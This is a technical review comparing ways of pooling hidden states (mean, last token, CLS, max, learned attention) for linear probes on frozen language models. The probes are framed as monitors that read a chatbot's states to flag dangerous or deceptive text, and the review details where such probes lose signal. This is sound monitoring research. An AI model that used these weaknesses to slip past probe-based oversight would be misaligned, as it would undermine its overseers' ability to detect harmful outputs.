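In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would contribute 4.2 times an equal share (1/1,000) to the mean, and the last token would contribute half an equal share.

The imbalance does the most harm when the end of a text changes the meaning of its beginning. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) compare "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The states of the shared opening are identical in both, so averaging makes the sentences look more alike than they are. They tested this on Mistral-7B, an open decoder, by asking which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. Mean pooling worked well when the difference that mattered was in the first half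 of the sentences, but poorly when it was in the second half.

Identical opening states in two texts affect a linear probe on the mean less than they affect a similarity measure. They add the same amount to both sums of token scores, and the later states can still separate the texts. Averaging dilutes the signal from those later states, as it would any signal confined to part of a text.

### The case for and against the last token

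The last state avoids the imbalance because it is the only one that can include every token. But it depends heavily on the last token itself, which supplies 60% of it in the toy model and would still supply about half at 1,000 tokens. When Springer and colleagues appended one random token to each of their test sentences, last-token readout went from fairly accurate to poor.

Training a decoder also shapes its last state to predict the next token. After an unfinished phrase, this mostly requires information about grammar and the immediate topic. Whether the whole text is deceptive or dangerous matters only to the extent that it changes what comes next. The last state may still contain some of this information, because intermediate layers also prepare information for later tokens to use, but training does not guarantee that a linear probe can read it from that state.

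The effect on accuracy depends on how the state is used. Springer and colleagues tested Mistral-7B without fine-tuning and found last-token vectors far worse than mean vectors for judging similarity. On classification tasks, where a trained classifier can pick out the useful directions, both scored 58.2.

The thousands of numbers in a hidden state have ample room for one more bit, so vector size hardly limits a probe for a yes-or-no label, despite the other common objection that a whole text has to fit into one vector. It is harder to know whether evidence from a distant token reaches the last position at all.

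### How far the over-squashing argument reaches

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about the last token's state in the last layer. The first, representational collapse, concerns a sequence and a copy that repeats the last token once. As the sequence grows, the two final states become arbitrarily close, because the softmax dispersion described earlier makes one extra token change the average less and less. Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so at some length the two states become indistinguishable.

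Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B on strings of ones. The difference between the two final states approached the limit of numerical precision at a length of around 50. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

The second result, over-squashing, concerns how strongly the final state responds to a small change in an input token. The bound on this response is a sum over all paths information can take from that token to the last position, moving forwards or staying in place at each layer. Each path counts in proportion to the attention weights along it. Earlier tokens have more paths, and so more chances to affect the final state. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 paths, and the next four have 10, 6, 3 and 1.

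With unlimited layers and the same attention weights in each, the final state depends only on the first token. In the toy model, after ten identical layers, the first of five tokens accounts for 85% of the last state and the last token for 0.6%. After 30 layers, the first token accounts for 99.9%. Real decoders do retain information about the token they have just read, because they could not continue a sentence without it. Barbero and colleagues call complete dependence on the first token a limiting case that many mechanisms prevent.

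The argument against last-token probes is weaker than it first appears. The path sum is an upper bound, so a large value doesn't guarantee a strong response. The derivation also treats attention weights as independent of the input, but a trained head can pick out a relevant token and copy it to the last position in one step. Finally, the bound is larger for early tokens, so it gives no reason to expect a decoder to forget the start of a long text. Models are known to retrieve facts better from the start or end of a text than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues use the bound to explain the advantage of the start, and attribute the advantage of the end to a learned preference for recent tokens.

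Collapse is a stricter limit, because no probe can separate two identical states. But the proof assumes that the last token is repeated and that positional information fades with distance. Without the repetition, the residual connection could keep the states apart. Few labels depend on whether the final token occurs once or twice. Mean pooling would not help with the repeated token either, because adding a token with state h to n states with mean m moves the mean by only (h − m)/(n + 1), which also vanishes as n grows.

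Pooling has an advantage when the decisive token is in the middle of the text. Residual connections carry that token's information through every layer at its own position, so a maximum over token scores can find it even if the last token's state holds no usable trace of it.

Barbero and colleagues' tests of the larger Gemini 1.5 are consistent with this, although they measured answers, not hidden states. When asked for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It found a zero at the start of the string more easily. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one improved its answers considerably, which suggests that the information was still recoverable. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) continues this line of analysis and cites earlier work for the claim that collapse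 disproportionately affects the last token. That claim does not imply that the last token's hidden state loses information about ordinary text labels.

### Attention sinks

The first position causes a separate problem for the mean. An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained decoders often put the surplus weight on the first token, which every later position can see. Such a token is called an attention sink. In the middle layers of many decoders, a few coordinates of its hidden state are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical values.

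One hidden state of that size can dominate an average. If its norm is 1,000 times that of an ordinary hidden state, it contributes at least ten times as much to the mean as all the other states combined in a 100-token text, and at least as much as the others combined in a 1,000-token text. Two short texts with the same sink then have nearly parallel mean vectors, even if their topics differ.

For a linear probe, the sink mainly adds information about length. Many decoders start every text with the same special token, and its state is always the same vector g because nothing comes before it. This vector adds w·g/n to the probe's score. If all texts have the same length, this contribution is constant and b can absorb it. If lengths vary, the contribution changes with n. For example, if w·g is 20s, where s is the noise unit from the previous section, the sink adds 0.2s at 100 tokens, which is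 twice the noise in the mean at that length, but only 0.02s at 1,000 tokens.

Training can remove the effect by making w orthogonal to g, but this brings no benefit if the training texts are all about equally long. If dangerous texts are longer than harmless ones, the probe can even gain accuracy by using the difference in length. Leaving the first position out of the mean is a simple precaution, but other tokens can also act as sinks, so checking the size of the hidden states before averaging is safer than assuming that only the first token is unusual.

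### Three repairs from text-embedding research

Researchers who build text embeddings, vectors used to search and compare texts, face the same choice of position and have developed several ways to handle it. They usually evaluate embeddings by the angles between them, without a trained classifier that could ignore unhelpful directions. Their methods may therefore improve embeddings more than they would improve a probe's results.

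Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, gives later positions more weight in the mean:

wᵢ = i/(1 + 2 + … + n)

For five tokens, the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15. In the toy model, this cancels the imbalance exactly, because token j gets a share of j/30 from its own state and (6 − j)/30 through attention, which add up to one fifth for every token. The cancellation works for any text length but only for one layer. After two layers, the first of five tokens has 32.8% of the total weight, compared with 44.5% under a plain mean. The weighting also nearly eliminates a sink at the first position, cutting its weight about 500-fold at 1,000 tokens.

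The drawback of position weighting is that evidence near the start has little influence. The last 29% of a long text receives half the weight, and the uneven weights raise the noise in the average by about 15%. A sparse signal is also still diluted, because every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Muennighoff fine-tuned decoders on sentence pairs and found that the weighted mean outperformed both the plain mean and the last token in a model with 125 million parameters. Its lead over the plain mean was larger in a model with 1.3 billion. The result is only weak evidence for probes on long texts, because the inputs had at most 75 tokens and fine-tuning can adapt hidden states to whichever pooling rule is in use.

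Springer and colleagues instead give the model the text twice, with an instruction to rewrite or repeat it, and average only over the tokens of the second copy. Each of those tokens can attend to the whole first copy, so even the opening words of the second copy can reflect how the text ends. To check this, they averaged only those opening words, using sentences that began identically but varied in their endings. The averages were typically closer for sentences with matching endings, whereas with a single copy they would be identical regardless of the endings.

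On a broad set of embedding tasks, repetition raised Mistral-7B's average from 45.9 to 55.1 without fine-tuning. The improvement was less uniform than the paper claims, because the smaller of two Llama 2 models improved on average but scored lower on retrieval and on classifying pairs of texts. After fine-tuning, repetition raised Mistral-7B's average with last-token readout by only 0.7 points, from 64.0 to 64.7.

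A summary prompt keeps the last-token readout but changes what the last state has to predict. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) puts each sentence into a template that ends with "means in one word:" and an opening quotation mark. The next token should then summarize the sentence, so predicting it depends on the sentence's meaning. For "A jockey riding a horse", the word closest to the resulting state was "equestrian". Without the one-word limit, the closest was a word like "The", which could begin a longer explanation.

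The table compares these repairs on frozen models. The similarity scores involve no trained classifier, while the classification scores do.

| Repair | Compared with | Model | Similarity | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input, mean (Springer and colleagues) | Plain mean | Mistral-7B | 57.0 → 72.4 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Summary prompt, last token (Springer and colleagues) | Plain last token | Mistral-7B | 34.0 → 70.1 | 58.2 → 66.0 |
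| Summary prompt, last token (Jiang and colleagues) | Plain mean | OPT-6.7B | 51.0 → 72.1 | 89.6 → 91.3 |

Similarity scores rise by 15 to 36 points and classification scores by 2 to 8. The classification results are more relevant to probes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the classifiers were logistic regressions on frozen states, so they were effectively probes. Almost half of the classifiers' total gain came from one of seven tasks, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The average gain on the other six was about one point.

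Summary prompts are also sensitive to wording. When Jiang and colleagues removed a single full stop from a similar template for BERT, its similarity score fell from 73.4 to 33.9. Springer and colleagues found the summary prompt much more sensitive to phrasing than repetition. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that one-word prompts mainly help generative models without fine-tuning, and do not consistently help BERT-style encoders or fine-tuned models, so they suit probes on decoders. *FrameEOL* (2025) later used one-word prompts to group words by the kind of situation they describe, and *mEOL* (2026) applied them to images and vector graphics.

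For a monitor that reads a chatbot's hidden states as it runs, position weighting adds almost no computation, while repeating the text requires a separate pass over twice as many tokens. Adding a summary request only at the end also takes little computation, because a causal mask leaves all earlier states unchanged and the model has to process only the few new tokens. But Jiang and colleagues' template also puts words before the text, so their results do not directly measure the effect of adding a request only at the end.

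## Experiments on encoders: the CLS token against the average

Comparisons between a single state and a pooled vector are older than BERT. Before transformers, most sentence encoders were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update one running state, so the last state depends on the whole sentence. The usual form was the bidirectional LSTM, which adds a second network that runs from right to left and joins the two states at every word. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built sentence vectors from the states of such encoders by either keeping the last state or taking the coordinate-wise maximum over all states.

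They created ten probing tasks, which later studies of BERT reused. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long and taken from a corpus of books. The table gives accuracy in per cent for encoders trained to translate English into French and for encoders with random weights.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Guessing | Last, trained | Maximum, trained | Last, random | Maximum, random |
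|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Number of words, in six bands | 20.0 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 36.7 | 73.3 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 88.8 |
| Tree depth | Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 42.4 | 51.7 | 28.5 | 46.2 |
| Top constituents | Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 70.6 |
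| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 89.2 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural | 50.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Object number | Singular or plural | 50.0 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 74.7 | 81.9 |
| Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb replaces the original | 50.0 | 52.0 | 73.2 | 51.1 | 73.3 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

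With the trained encoders, max pooling beats the last state by 21 points on odd man out, 11 on bigram shift and 9 on tree depth. On the other seven tasks the gap is at most about four points, and the last state does better on sentence length. A swapped pair of words or an out-of-place word is a local error, which max pooling can pick up at any position, while the last state has to retain information about it through every later step.

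Each trained encoder learned to translate through its own readout, so the two trained columns describe different encoders of the same design. The difference between their scores comes partly from training. Encoders with random weights avoid this problem, and with them the maximum scores higher on nine of the ten tasks.

The odd-man-out result is harder to trust. Max pooling scores 73.3 with random weights and almost exactly the same after most kinds of training, so the score depends little on anything the encoder learned about meaning. On a sample that human judges also rated, the random encoder's probe labeled 83% of the sentences as modified, when about half were, and Conneau and colleagues found no clear reason for its errors.

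Some of the maximum's lead could be an artefact if the probing experiments included padding when they took the maximum. Padding is the filler that programs add to short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. Wieting and Kiela (2019) point out in *No Training Required* that InferSent, a well-known encoder of the same design, had included it. A version with corrected padding scored 83.4 instead of 86.3 on product reviews, though it gained on some other tasks.

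### Four readouts on BERT

In *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared CLS, the mean and the coordinate-wise maximum on frozen BERT, along with SEP, a separator token that BERT's input format places at the end of each passage. Their tests included the ten probing tasks and a range of ordinary classification and similarity tasks. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best result any of their models achieved on that task, then averaged these percentages over BERT's 12 layers.

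| Task category | Mean | Maximum | CLS | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 84.5 | 80.7 | 34.1 | 13.0 |
| Text classification | 95.4 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| Entailment | 89.3 | 87.1 | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Surface information | 78.9 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Syntactic information | 86.0 | 75.7 | 78.2 | 72.2 |
| Semantic information | 93.7 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 86.7 |
| Average | 88.0 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 61.6 |

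The mean performs best in all six categories. The maximum, which did very well in recurrent encoders, performs worse than even CLS in three of them.

The overall gap of 19 points between CLS and the mean exaggerates what a probe would gain from averaging. Similarity and surface information together account for 14 of those points, and similarity scores depend heavily on how one compares the vectors. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors and correlated the result with human ratings. CLS vectors from BERT scored 29.2 and mean vectors 54.8, both below the 61.3 scored by plain averages of older word vectors. But with a logistic regression on top, CLS averaged 84.7 over seven classification tasks and the mean 84.9, and CLS was slightly better at detecting paraphrases.

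Reimers and Gurevych attribute the difference to the trained classifier, which can weight coordinates differently, while cosine treats them all equally. Probes are also trained classifiers, so the second comparison is the relevant one for them, and the choice between CLS and the mean made little difference there.

### How the gap changes with task and layer

Averaging over 12 layers also puts CLS at a disadvantage. At the input to the first layer, the CLS vector is the same for every sentence, so a probe on it cannot distinguish between sentences. A mean over the other tokens already contains information about which words are present. CLS receives this information only through attention, one layer at a time.

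Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained logistic regressions on CLS and on the mean at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that applies the same weights in every layer. The tasks were bigram shift, coordination inversion and odd man out. The mean generally did better on all three tasks and for all three encoders, though only slightly on coordination inversion for BERT and ALBERT. Bigram shift was by far the easiest task. On odd man out, RoBERTa did best at every layer and ALBERT trailed.

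*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) reports the mean's accuracy at each layer of BERT and its lead over CLS. The mean excludes CLS. Both figures are given to two decimals, so the CLS values below, calculated by subtraction, may be off by a point. Each cell gives the mean first and CLS second.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best layer for each |
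|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.91 / 0.88 |
| Bigram shift | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Tense | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Object number | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
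| Coordination inversion | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.78 |

When each readout uses its own best layer, the mean leads by at most 5 points, and CLS is slightly ahead on two of the five tasks. Averaging over all 12 layers, as Ma and colleagues did, would increase the mean's lead from 4 points to 8 on bigram shift and from 3 to 19 on sentence length.

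Averaging works well for predicting sentence length because BERT adds a position signal to every input token, and the average of those signals depends on the number of tokens. The signal fades in higher layers, but Mohebbi and colleagues traced which tokens contributed most to the probes' predictions and found that SEP and the full stop retained part of it.

On bigram shift, CLS seems to lag behind the other tokens. Swapping two words changes the representations of those words most, and a mean over the tokens already reaches 0.84 at layer 3. CLS is at 0.65 at that layer and reaches 0.87 about six layers later. Attention may gradually carry evidence of the swap from the affected words to CLS, which would explain the lag.

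Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the sentence. Evidence of tense is therefore available at many positions, and CLS and the average perform almost equally from layer 5 onwards. For object number, the corresponding share is only 78.7%, and CLS stays four to six points behind the average in most layers.

Coordination inversion, which reverses the natural order of events as in "I cut myself and the glass broke", is the only task where CLS leads in several consecutive layers. BERT's next-sentence prediction training offers a better explanation for this than dilution by averaging, since it taught CLS to register whether one passage follows from another. Averaging does dilute the evidence, which gathers in the hidden state of the joining word, "and" or "but", while the other words hardly change. But bigram shift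 also changes very few tokens, and the mean wins there. Mosbach and colleagues did not find the same CLS advantage in BERT, but they used a case-sensitive version of the model and included CLS in the mean, so a difference of two to four points between the studies is not surprising.

### What a low CLS score says about a model

A model can capture information about a sentence as a whole and still score poorly on a CLS probe. On coordination inversion, Mosbach and colleagues found RoBERTa much worse than BERT and ALBERT when they probed CLS, but better than both when they probed the mean, even though the hidden states were the same in both tests. They attribute the weak CLS result to the fact that RoBERTa, unlike the other two, had no sentence-level training task.

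The choice between CLS and the average could affect published comparisons of models. In *Universal and Independent*, Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022) probed two multilingual encoders on 1,927 grammatical tasks in 104 languages. Their software can also average over tokens, but they used CLS because it is "widely accepted". XLM-R scored slightly worse on average than multilingual BERT. XLM-R follows RoBERTa's recipe and has no sentence-level training task, so the use of CLS alone might explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with the mean would be an easy way to check.

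A high score for the mean also needs careful interpretation. In *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models*, Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues (2020) built 48,060 sentences with relative clauses. Half were ungrammatical, for example because they used "which" instead of "who" for a person. The mean gave significantly higher accuracy than CLS for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, with best results of 84.6%, 85.5% and 83.0%. They took this as a sign that CLS encodes sentence-level information poorly.

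But much of the mean's accuracy on these sentences comes from individual words. At the input layer, where tokens have not yet received information from one another, a mean probe reached 79.7% on BERT and 80.1% on RoBERTa. Most training sentences with "who" were grammatical, and the input-layer probes apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of good grammar. They correctly classified fewer than 2% of the sentences in which "who" had wrongly replaced "which". On the same sentences, probes at the best layers reached 47.9% for BERT and 50.0% for RoBERTa, no better than chance. Some of the mean's lead over CLS may therefore reflect better access to individual words that correlate with grammaticality.

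### After fine-tuning

In their layer-by-layer study, Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned the three encoders on four tasks and then probed them again. The table covers two of these tasks, both trained through CLS, namely CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). It gives the average change in probing accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points. Changes in the lower layers were mostly much smaller.

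| Encoder and probing task | CoLA, CLS | CoLA, mean | SST-2, CLS | SST-2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bigram shift | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| BERT, coordination inversion | +1.90 | +0.29 | −1.15 | −0.85 |
| BERT, odd man out | +0.26 | −0.29 | −1.28 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, bigram shift | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| RoBERTa, coordination inversion | +1.84 | +0.02 | −0.63 | −3.83 |
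| RoBERTa, odd man out | +1.05 | −0.55 | −2.40 | −3.61 |
| ALBERT, bigram shift | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
| ALBERT, coordination inversion | −1.53 | −1.19 | −2.87 | −1.53 |
| ALBERT, odd man out | −1.39 | −1.40 | −2.75 | −2.82 |

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA raised the score on bigram shift, a test of word order, by 5.35 points when the probe read the CLS token, but by only 1.74 points when it read the mean over tokens. Most of the gain at CLS therefore seems to be information that was already present at other tokens. Fine-tuning rarely lifted a probe clearly above the score that the mean had reached on the original model.

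RoBERTa's attention weights support this reading. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CoLA through the CLS token, attention from the CLS position spread over many more tokens in the last three layers. When they fine-tuned through the mean instead, the attention pattern at CLS changed little. Fine-tuning through CLS apparently trained the model to gather into that token information that averaging would have supplied.

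Training on SST-2 lowered nearly every score under both readouts, so a shift of information towards CLS cannot explain the whole effect. It also damaged the models' ability to predict hidden words more than training on CoLA did. The mean's lower accuracy shows that a linear probe can no longer recover the information as well, though fine-tuning may not have erased it. RoBERTa's coordination-inversion score fell by 3.83 points with the mean and by 0.63 with CLS, so the mean is not always the steadier measure.

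If the encoder trains with the readout it will later use, most of the difference between CLS and the mean disappears. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT separately with each of three readouts and ran every configuration with ten random seeds. They then measured cosine similarity on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs:

| Training | Mean | CLS | Coordinate-wise maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral | 80.78 | 79.80 | 79.07 |
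| Predicting human similarity ratings | 87.44 | 86.62 | 69.92 |

Without fine-tuning, the mean led CLS by 30 points on this benchmark's test set. After fine-tuning, only the maximum differed much, losing more than 17 points when the encoder was trained to predict the similarity rating. *SimCSE* (2021), which trains encoders to place related sentences close together, also found little difference between pooling methods after training on labelled pairs. A ranking of readouts on fine-tuned encoders is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on frozen ones.

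### What newer experiments add

These studies date from 2018 to 2022, and recent work on frozen encoders has mostly moved on to other questions. One fresh comparison comes from *Lost in State Space* (2026), which probes Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent state. It uses frozen RoBERTa as a reference, with a small neural network as the probe:

| Task | RoBERTa, CLS | RoBERTa, mean | Mamba, mean |
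|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2), accuracy | 82.8% | 87.7% | 84.4% |
| Acceptability (CoLA), Matthews correlation | 0.265 | 0.475 | 0.253 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC), accuracy | 70.9% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The mean again beats CLS on all three tasks, even with a non-linear probe. On paraphrases, the CLS probe scores barely above the 66.5% or so that always giving the more common answer would achieve. On sentiment and paraphrases, RoBERTa looks slightly worse than Mamba when probed through CLS, but clearly better when probed through the mean. The sentiment scores come from a single run, but on the other two tasks the gap between CLS and the mean is far larger than the variation across three runs.

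RoBERTa dates from 2019, and there is less evidence for ModernBERT, a more recent encoder with an updated design. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) reports that ModernBERT's average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, drops from 90.5 with full fine-tuning to 71.2 with frozen weights. The choice of readout could therefore affect results much more in a frozen model, but these figures do not compare CLS with the mean. For its embedding tests, the paper trains an attention-based pooler on the frozen features. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) finds similar results for the mean and the maximum, but it fine-tunes BERT and applies them across layers, so it also does not show whether CLS or the mean over tokens works better in a frozen model.

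CLS remains a common default. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for signs of machine-written text using only the CLS state, at all 12 layers. This may do little harm with BERT, because CLS comes close to the mean in the upper layers on most of Mohebbi and colleagues' tasks, but the same choice would be riskier with RoBERTa.

*Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which studies encoders and decoders for DNA, uses a more careful design. It tests the mean, the maximum, CLS, the last token, attention and a top-k rule with both linear and non-linear probes, wherever the model's architecture allows. It uses the best test score only to measure how much the readout matters. To choose a readout, it compares scores on a held-out 10% of the training data before using the test set. Choosing among a dozen combinations by test score usually overstates the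 winner's performance.

There seems to be no published comparison of this kind between CLS and the mean on frozen ModernBERT. ModernBERT, like RoBERTa, was trained without next-sentence prediction, so RoBERTa is probably the better precedent and the mean is probably the safer first choice.

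## Experiments on learned attention pooling

The best fixed rule for pooling or selecting a frozen encoder's tokens depends on the model, layer and task. Attention pooling instead learns how to weight the tokens during training. In published tests it often beats a single fixed rule used throughout, but it rarely beats the best fixed rule for a given dataset by much, and the gains are hard to separate from differences in training and probe size.

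### Inside an attention probe

The single-head probe described earlier has a query vector q, which sets each token's weight, and a value vector v, which sets its score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a larger version in August 2025, in a study by Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose. Their probe has several heads, each with its own query and value, and a learned number β per head that makes the weights rise or fall along the text:

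s = Σᵣ Σⱼ aᵣⱼ(vᵣ·hⱼ), where aᵣⱼ = exp(qᵣ·hⱼ + βᵣj) / Σₖ exp(qᵣ·hₖ + βᵣk)

Here r indexes the heads and j indexes the tokens. In a language model, every token has its own query, which the model compares with other tokens. Each probe head instead uses the same query for all texts, so each token gets only one weight per head.

Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, so a linear mean probe has 8,192 weights, a one-head attention probe has 16,384, and an eight-head probe with position biases has 131,080. When the label has many classes, each head has one value vector per class but still only one query vector. For a 77-class task, a one-head attention probe therefore has just over 1% more weights than a mean probe.

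Training adjusts queries and values together. EleutherAI starts with random values and queries of zero, which give every token the same weight, so the probe begins as a mean probe with random weights. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that handles images and text will answer correctly, similarly starts its single query near zero. At q = 0, the score responds to a small change in the query as follows:

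∂s/∂q = (1/n) Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)(hⱼ − h̄)

The right side is large in directions that distinguish high-scoring tokens from the average token of the same text. For a positive text, where the score should go up, training therefore moves the query in those directions. The query can learn only from scores that the value vector already produces, which are random at the start. The random values are still useful, because heads that started with identical values as well as identical queries would receive identical updates and stay identical.

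Kramár and colleagues point out that an attention probe on a running chatbot does not need to recompute the softmax at every new token. For each head, the probe can keep running sums of the unnormalised weights and of those weights times the values, then divide the second sum by the first.

### The fixed rules it contains

Some settings of a one-head probe reproduce rules from earlier sections:

| Setting | Resulting rule |
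|---|---|
| q = 0 and β = 0 | Mean |
| β → +∞ | Last token |
| β → −∞ | First token |
| β = 0 and q = v/φ | Softmax by own score, with temperature φ |
| β = 0 and q = λv, with λ → ∞ | Maximum of scores |

Attention pooling can reproduce the mean exactly, but it can only approximate reading the last token alone. With q = 0, the last token of a long text has a weight of 1 − e^(−β), so β has to reach 4.6 for that weight to be 99%.

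Without a position bias, the probe can reproduce last-token readout only if some direction in the hidden states distinguishes the final token from the others. This is easy when every text ends with the same chat marker, but harder when the text ends with a full stop, because other sentences in the text end the same way.

### Kantamneni and colleagues' stronger baseline

Attention probes first appeared as a baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers used the decoder Gemma 2 9B and read only the last token in most experiments.

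An earlier study by another group found a small advantage for probes on sparse features, but it took the maximum of each feature over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, these probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for sparse-feature probes that read only the last token. This comparison favored the max-pooled probes because they could use every token, while the baseline used only one. The researchers therefore added a one-head attention probe without a position bias to the ordinary probes, and selected between pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe by validation score. The sparse-feature probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

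Adding the attention probe as an option strengthened the baseline, but the probe did not consistently outperform last-token readout. It raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.812 on hate speech and from 0.780 to 0.872 on recognising places in Manhattan. It lowered the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.867 on paraphrase detection and by about 0.03 on each of three sets of facts from Wikidata. Last-token readout scored higher on at least 20 of the 60 datasets, though mostly by less than 0.01.

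### EleutherAI's comparison of heads

EleutherAI compared attention probes with both fixed rules on two small decoders, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers each. Some of the datasets came from MOSAIC, an earlier project on classifying text with sparse features, and included product reviews, news topics, bank customers' questions and attempts to jailbreak a chatbot. The rest came from *Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of individual neurons, from which EleutherAI kept only the datasets with one label per text.

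Averaging over tokens generally beat reading the last token on MOSAIC but generally did worse on *Neurons in a Haystack*. The study does not explain the difference. Many of the MOSAIC labels are topics or intentions that show throughout a text, which would favour averaging.

On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean. Probes with one head gave mixed results, even against a mean probe with a weaker optimiser. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On *Neurons in a Haystack*, even one head improved on the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token, and the results were noisy. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever fixed rule is better for a given dataset. They are still useful when the better rule is not known in advance, although one could also choose the rule using a validation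 set.

Since the attention probe contains last-token readout as a limit, one might expect it never to do worse. But the guarantee covers only the lowest error that the probe could reach on the training texts, and even there only as β grows without bound. Training may not find that solution. The position bias starts out small, and at uniform weights it changes according to

∂s/∂β = (1/n) Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)(j − (n+1)/2)

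so β grows only if later tokens already have more helpful scores than earlier ones under the current value vector. Early in training, that vector is adapting to the average and not to the final token.

The number of training steps can also limit how large β becomes. AdamW, the optimiser EleutherAI used for attention probes, usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, 500 steps could raise β to roughly 0.5, which gives the last token a weight of only 39%. The query can partly compensate if the final token is distinctive. Weight decay also limits β, because it pulls parameters towards zero.

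Even a perfectly trained attention probe could do worse than a last-token probe on new texts. It has more ways to fit the training set, and some of them rely on patterns that occur there only by chance. A last-token probe cannot make those particular mistakes because its token weights are fixed.

### Ten heads and an extra network

Kramár and colleagues report much better results for attention in an appendix that repeats their work on public data. They used Gemma 2 9B again, with datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, and trained each probe with 100 random seeds per dataset. In the appendix's table, the median AUROC is 0.9834 for a ten-head attention probe and 0.9513 for logistic regression. The appendix's text gives the medians as 0.975 and 0.944, but the gap is still about 0.03. The text also puts the number of datasets at 12, but its list and the table each contain nine. Averaging the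 table's nine scores gives about 0.976 and 0.948, so the text's figures may be averages mislabelled as medians.

The logistic regression results come from Kantamneni and colleagues and use the last token, so the gap between logistic regression and the attention probe does not show how attention compares with mean pooling. The attention probe also passes each hidden state through a two-layer network, 100 units wide, before computing queries and values. With Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional hidden states, the probe has about 370,000 weights, roughly a hundred times as many as logistic regression. Only 2,000 of those weights belong to the ten attention heads.

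For some of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues' one-head linear probe provides an intermediate step:

| Dataset | Last token, logistic regression | One head, linear | Ten heads after the extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| News, politics | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
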